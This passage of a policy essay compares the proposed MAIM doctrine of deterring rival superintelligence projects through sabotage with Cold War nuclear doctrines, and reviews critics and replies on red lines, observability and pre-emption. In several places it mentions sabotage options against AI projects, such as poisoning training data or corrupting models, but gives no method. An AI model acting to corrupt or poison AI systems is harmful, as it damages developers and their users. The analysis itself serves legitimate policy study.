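Neither Washington nor Beijing has adopted MAIM, so nobody can measure its effect. The nuclear record is still useful for judging it, because a government that announced MAIM would face several of the problems that McNamara, Schlesinger and Brown faced. Critics have been raising some of these problems since March 2025, when RAND published the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). The main answer to the critics is *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), published that September. Adam Khoja is a researcher at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety.

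### Private authors and government plans

Schlesinger announced options for small nuclear strikes about two years before his planners could carry them out. But he gave the planners their orders, so a Soviet analyst who doubted that the options existed in 1974 had good reason to expect them soon. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cannot order anyone to sabotage a data centre. A Chinese analyst can learn from their paper what three well-connected Americans think governments will do, but very little about what the American government has prepared.

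Their best defence is that the threat needs no announcement. They argue that any government can see that big AI projects are easy to sabotage and that no great power would let a rival dominate it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* suggested that the threat of intervention alone might be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already have the job of spying on foreign AI laboratories and preparing attacks on foreign data centres. If so, governments have plans without a declared doctrine, which reverses the usual gap. Bundy's "existential deterrence" was a similar argument about nuclear weapons.

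Bundy's argument, however, relied on weapons that everyone knew about. Soviet leaders knew, without seeing the SIOP, that American warheads could destroy their cities. Sabotage of a major AI project is much less certain to work. A state that has the means to attack may also decide not to, as the United States did with China's nuclear programme.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of highly advanced AI, reasonably asks why nobody has seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls if the incentives to stop rival projects are so strong. A possible answer is that no project has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke them. That may be true, but then nobody can test MAIM's prediction until a crisis.

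In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that governments would behave as MAIM predicts. They pointed out that a government would have to realise it was about to be dominated and then be willing to risk war over it. Most people now regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But their reply implies that governments do not yet behave as MAIM describes.

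There is little evidence about Chinese views. In early 2026, Mazarr reported in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most accounts of official Chinese thinking found no sense of an approaching strategic defeat. According to Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026), China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. This supports the view that Chinese security officials are paying attention. But a danger to power grids and networks is a much smaller worry than American domination of the world, and the minister could respond to it with better defences.

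Wildeford and Delaney also complained that the paper blurs prediction and recommendation. In the comments below their article, one reader who defended the paper conceded that it could have been clearer. The reader took its recommendation to be that governments should keep AI projects vulnerable even if technology makes them easier to hide or protect. Delaney's later *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the core of the paper's argument as a forecast of what great powers would do.

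The absence of a government plan is a serious problem for the recommendation, because two governments cannot agree to leave their data centres exposed, or make their readiness for sabotage common knowledge, without saying so themselves. It does not refute the prediction, since governments may act on incentives they have never discussed in public.

### Weapons that lose their value on display

Secret access to a rival's computers loses its value once the rival learns of it, unlike Gilpatric's bombers and submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest poisoning a project's training data, corrupting the model itself, or disrupting the software that handles faulty chips. They count it as an advantage that some of these attacks would leave few signs, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference.

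But an attack can't send a message if nobody notices it. If engineers blame a failed training run on a bug, they will fix what they can and start again, and their government will learn nothing about the other side's resolve. A government that wants to deter has to reveal something about how it can attack, and the methods it reveals may then stop working.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage can deter either way. This is true in the sense that ministers would become less willing to fund large projects if they kept failing, whoever was responsible. MIRI calls this deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and contrasts it with deterrence by punishment, which threatens consequences that outweigh the gains even if the action succeeds. Nuclear retaliation is punishment, whereas most of the sabotage in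 *Superintelligence Strategy* is denial and deters only if it is very likely to succeed.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage is enough to stop a rival's AI programme. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and colleagues argued that a government loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. MIRI thought that sabotage would only cause delay. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's essay also describes war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither in any game its author had seen, which he admitted was a limited sample.

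Delay makes a large difference to the sums. The previous section's invented figures, with superintelligence worth 100 (*G*) and sabotage costing 10 (*L*), put the chance of sabotage needed to deter a government at about 91%, but they assumed that sabotage ended the project. If a sabotaged project still has a chance *r* of winning later, the threshold rises to

*G* / (*G* × (1 − *r*) + *L*).

At *r* = 5%, the government will race unless it thinks sabotage is at least 95% likely. At 10%, the threshold reaches 100%, and above that the government will race even if sabotage is certain.

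Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They want to gain some years for governments to build better ways of checking on each other. A government that raced anyway would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research, and it might avoid the most provocative methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that deterrence would probably slow AI progress without permanently halting it, and still consider it promising. This defence of MAIM is sensible, though part of it concerns the benefits of sabotaging a project, which successful deterrence would make unnecessary.

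The overt end of the escalation ladder is easier to display, since everyone knows that both countries have missiles that can hit a building, but it is hard to make anyone believe they would use them. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

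Wildeford and Delaney add that an attack might itself invite nuclear retaliation. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear reply to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same threat to defend MAIM. They say it shows that a vague threat can work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But if the threat works, it should also discourage China from attacking the power plants that supply data centres, which are among the targets the MAIM paper suggests. Quietly corrupting a training run would probably not risk nuclear war, but China could not show in advance that it could do so.

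A public plan for missile strikes would therefore be hard to believe, and a believable plan for covert sabotage would have to stay mostly secret. A threat to cut off chip supplies may avoid both problems. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. A government could threaten this openly without revealing a secret, and a blockade would be far less dangerous than a missile strike. But the threat would work best for the country that depended less on the other's suppliers, so the deterrence would not be very mutual.

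### The missing red line

Assured destruction specified the share of Soviet people and industry to be destroyed, which gave Congress a measure of how many weapons were enough. Soviet leaders did not need that figure to work out what would bring retaliation, because a nuclear attack on the United States would have been unmistakable. MAIM has no measure of how much capacity for sabotage is enough, and no easily recognisable step in AI development that would trigger an attack.

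Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, visible attacks and retaliation almost certain to succeed. They concluded that each feature was either missing or in doubt for AI development. Their main worry about red lines was that a country could advance towards superintelligence in steps each too small to justify an attack.

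Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He thinks this would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. MIRI objected that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. The time between harmless automated programming and a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal might be very short. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that, and its abilities can grow after training. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

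The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can watch chips, computing power and data centres, but these may not track progress very well. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than American ones, partly because of better algorithms. A government could also overestimate a rival, taking a purchase of chips for a national cloud service as the start of a race. The rival might spread false information to look less advanced than it was. And the spying each side would need to watch the other is hard to distinguish from spying to steal the technology.

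Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. They worry that two governments might each conclude that they could win a war. A paper published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing are both wrong to treat AI as a kind of weapon that inspectors could count and treaties could cap. On this view, they are competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent.

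Even with good intelligence, a government would often sabotage the wrong AI projects if dangerous ones were rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 200 large projects are attempting a fully automated research programme. An intelligence service flags nine of them, but it also flags 19 (10%) of the other 190. A government that sabotaged all 28 flagged projects would hit the wrong target about two-thirds of the time and still miss one dangerous project. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1%, about 83% of the flagged projects would be dangerous.

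Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a useful red line, since disrupting a huge fleet of AI systems that were designing their successors would clearly be warranted. They think most forecasts give such a fleet months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines, because laws govern behaviour even with deliberately loose words such as "reasonable". They add that governments could clarify their positions through regular talks.

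The nuclear record partly supports keeping threats ambiguous, as the United States has done for decades. But American threats have been vague mostly about the response. If a cyberattack took down the power grid, everyone would know the grid was down, but not what the president would do next. Under MAIM, governments would also have to argue about whether the event that triggers a response had happened. Russia's 2024 doctrine has a milder form of this problem, because an enemy can see which territory it has taken but can only guess when the loss becomes a "critical threat".

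The gradual automation of research makes it harder to declare a limit. Rendall and colleagues think AI is arguably already in the early stages of improving itself, because AI coding agents have become so important in building AI. If they are right, a government would need to announce which further step it would not tolerate, and explain why it had tolerated the earlier ones. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, a government can use mild sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far. But the rival would have to notice the sabotage and work out what prompted it.

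Inspections would help more than anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs inspections to monitor a red line and could not make a convincing threat about one it could not monitor. The government could escape the circle by threatening something unrelated to AI, but that would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments will not hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage provides one. They are probably right about the motive, but until the inspections were in place, each side would be making threats about projects it could not see clearly.

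MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, for example at the making of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. Of the proposals in the debate, this comes closest to the simple numbers of assured destruction, because a government can estimate computing power more easily than an AI's intelligence. It would also stop much useful AI work, a drawback that MIRI accepts. Hendrycks and Khoja do not oppose earlier red lines, and say that better monitoring could make them possible.

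### How a rival might misread the proposal

McNamara meant his Ann Arbor speech to make a nuclear war less destructive, but Soviet leaders had reason to fear that it prepared the way for a first strike. MAIM invites that kind of suspicion more directly because it proposes acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja openly describe mutual assured destruction as retaliation and MAIM as pre-emption, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike.

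*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a formal model from December 2025, helps to explain why pre-emption is tempting in an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) first considers a government deciding whether to launch a nuclear first strike. The government strikes only if the value of winning is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the cost of making the attempt. Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, winning has to be worth more than about 122. If the enemy's submarines cut that chance to 10%, winning has to be worth more than 9,100. A secure second strike therefore makes waiting the better choice, because a government that waits survives.

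In the model's AI race, a government that waits may not survive. A rival that builds AGI will either keep control of it and dominate everyone, or lose control and make everyone suffer. Nobody can retaliate afterwards, so each side wants to build it first. MAIM is meant to work before the winner finishes, so this does not refute it, but governments would have to act early, when their information was worst. Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each side expects an attack if it looks close to success, and therefore attacks first.

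McNamara's Ann Arbor proposal favoured the stronger side, but MAIM favours whichever side is behind, because sabotage stops the leader. The National Institute for Public Policy's paper argues that China is behind in AI models and chips and gains by slowing others down. An American official could therefore see MAIM as favouring Beijing, and Wildeford and Delaney expect American politicians to call it giving in to blackmail. A Chinese official could instead notice that three Americans want Washington to build up its cyber weapons while China leaves its data centres exposed. Each official could sincerely think the other side had the better deal.

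Protecting data centres could also cause a misunderstanding. Soviet generals took lightly protected American silos as evidence of a planned first strike. Under MAIM, a rival would see heavy protection as a sign of a bid for dominance. The rival could be mistaken too, because the company may only be protecting its computers from thieves, terrorists and ordinary hackers.

Some of the alternatives that RAND researchers proposed in 2026 depend on protection. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI industry so that nobody could hope to cripple it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry. They say their strategy was inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War, when submarines and hardened silos made an attack less tempting. A government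 that believed in MAIM would see the same steps as preparation for a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile attack, and they think deterrence would then be dangerously unstable.

Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Western governments discounted Brezhnev's no-first-use pledge of 1982, and a promise not to interfere with a rival's computers would be even harder to check. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to work. He therefore centres his strategy on resilience, because a country that can withstand sabotage has less need to trust its rivals not to attempt it.

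His confidence depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, through thousands of small steps. He concedes that a single sudden threshold could change everything. Hendrycks and Khoja think a small lead could become an overwhelming one soon after AI systems begin doing all the research. Much of the disagreement about MAIM is therefore about how fast AI will progress, a question the nuclear record cannot settle.

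The best reply to the claim that MAIM is destabilising is that the AI race itself causes the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would push governments towards early attacks whether or not anyone had published a doctrine. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. In their view, MAIM adds an agreed ladder of responses, regular talks and inspections.

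They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a published doctrine could also make attacks easier to order. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that, as governments come to understand superintelligence, they will find it fairly easy to justify disrupting a rival's project to their own people and to other countries. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also remove something that might stop a government from acting on a false alarm. Schlesinger's critics had a similar worry about limited nuclear options.

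### Readers at home

Foreign governments also have to consider what other purposes a published doctrine serves. McNamara and Schlesinger both used their doctrines in budget arguments at home. *Superintelligence Strategy* also has domestic purposes, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm presented it as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership". Hendrycks and Schmidt presented the comparison with mutual assured destruction to general readers in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

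A Chinese analyst could reasonably discount MAIM because American leadership in AI fits poorly with a doctrine in which no country gets too far ahead. The analyst might suspect that the doctrine is meant to restrain China while the United States leads. The authors' connections to the technology industry could add to the doubt, since people who sell AI have an interest in describing it as decisive. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence that is common among technologists.

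*Superintelligence Strategy* has a good answer to the worry that declared doctrine may not match war plans, because its argument does not depend on trust. Chinese engineers can work out whether their country's data centres could survive a missile or a skilled hacker. Khrushchev could check Gilpatric's speech in much the same way. But the speech came from the American government and the paper did not, so a Chinese official cannot learn from the paper whether Washington would attack.

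For a rival, official statements are better evidence on that question than a paper by three private citizens. In September 2026, as Rendall and colleagues note, President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His statement describes a race that Washington wants to win, and doesn't suggest that Washington would sabotage a rival or expects anyone to sabotage its own projects.

Domestic politics can make a doctrine more informative if it changes what a government pays for. A government could show that it accepted MAIM by leaving its AI projects exposed, as the United States might have done by leaving its cities undefended against Soviet missiles. At present this would prove little, because companies have their own reason to leave data centres exposed. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, serious protection would take time and effort away from competing, which a company in a hurry to build superintelligence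 would want to avoid. A rival looking at satellite images might therefore be unable to tell whether a government had renounced the race or was trying to win it.

MAIM may be more useful as a warning to Americans than as a message to Beijing. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to persuade Washington that a crash programme to build superintelligence would provoke China, and that does not require Beijing to trust them. But Beijing has never made the threat, so American officials who want to race can answer that the danger exists only in an American paper.

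The table compares MAIM with the three American nuclear doctrines that it most resembles.

| | Ann Arbor, 1962 | Assured destruction, 1963–68 | Schlesinger doctrine, 1974 | MAIM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | McNamara, secretary of defence | McNamara, secretary of defence | Schlesinger, secretary of defence | Three private citizens |
| Who controlled the means | The president, through McNamara and the military | The president, through McNamara and the military | The president, through Schlesinger and the military | Governments; the authors controlled none |
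| Whether a plan existed | Yes. SIOP-63 had options for sparing cities, and the Joint Chiefs approved it three days later | Partly. The SIOP could destroy Soviet cities, but it put military targets first | Not yet. The new plan took effect in 1976 | None known |
| What the rival could check | The approximate size of the American force, but not whether the United States would spare cities | The number of missiles and submarines and the decision to build missile defences, but not the target list | Missile numbers and tests, but not whether small strikes were ready | Large data centres and the weaknesses of its own projects, but not the other side's hidden means of sabotage or its willingness to use them |
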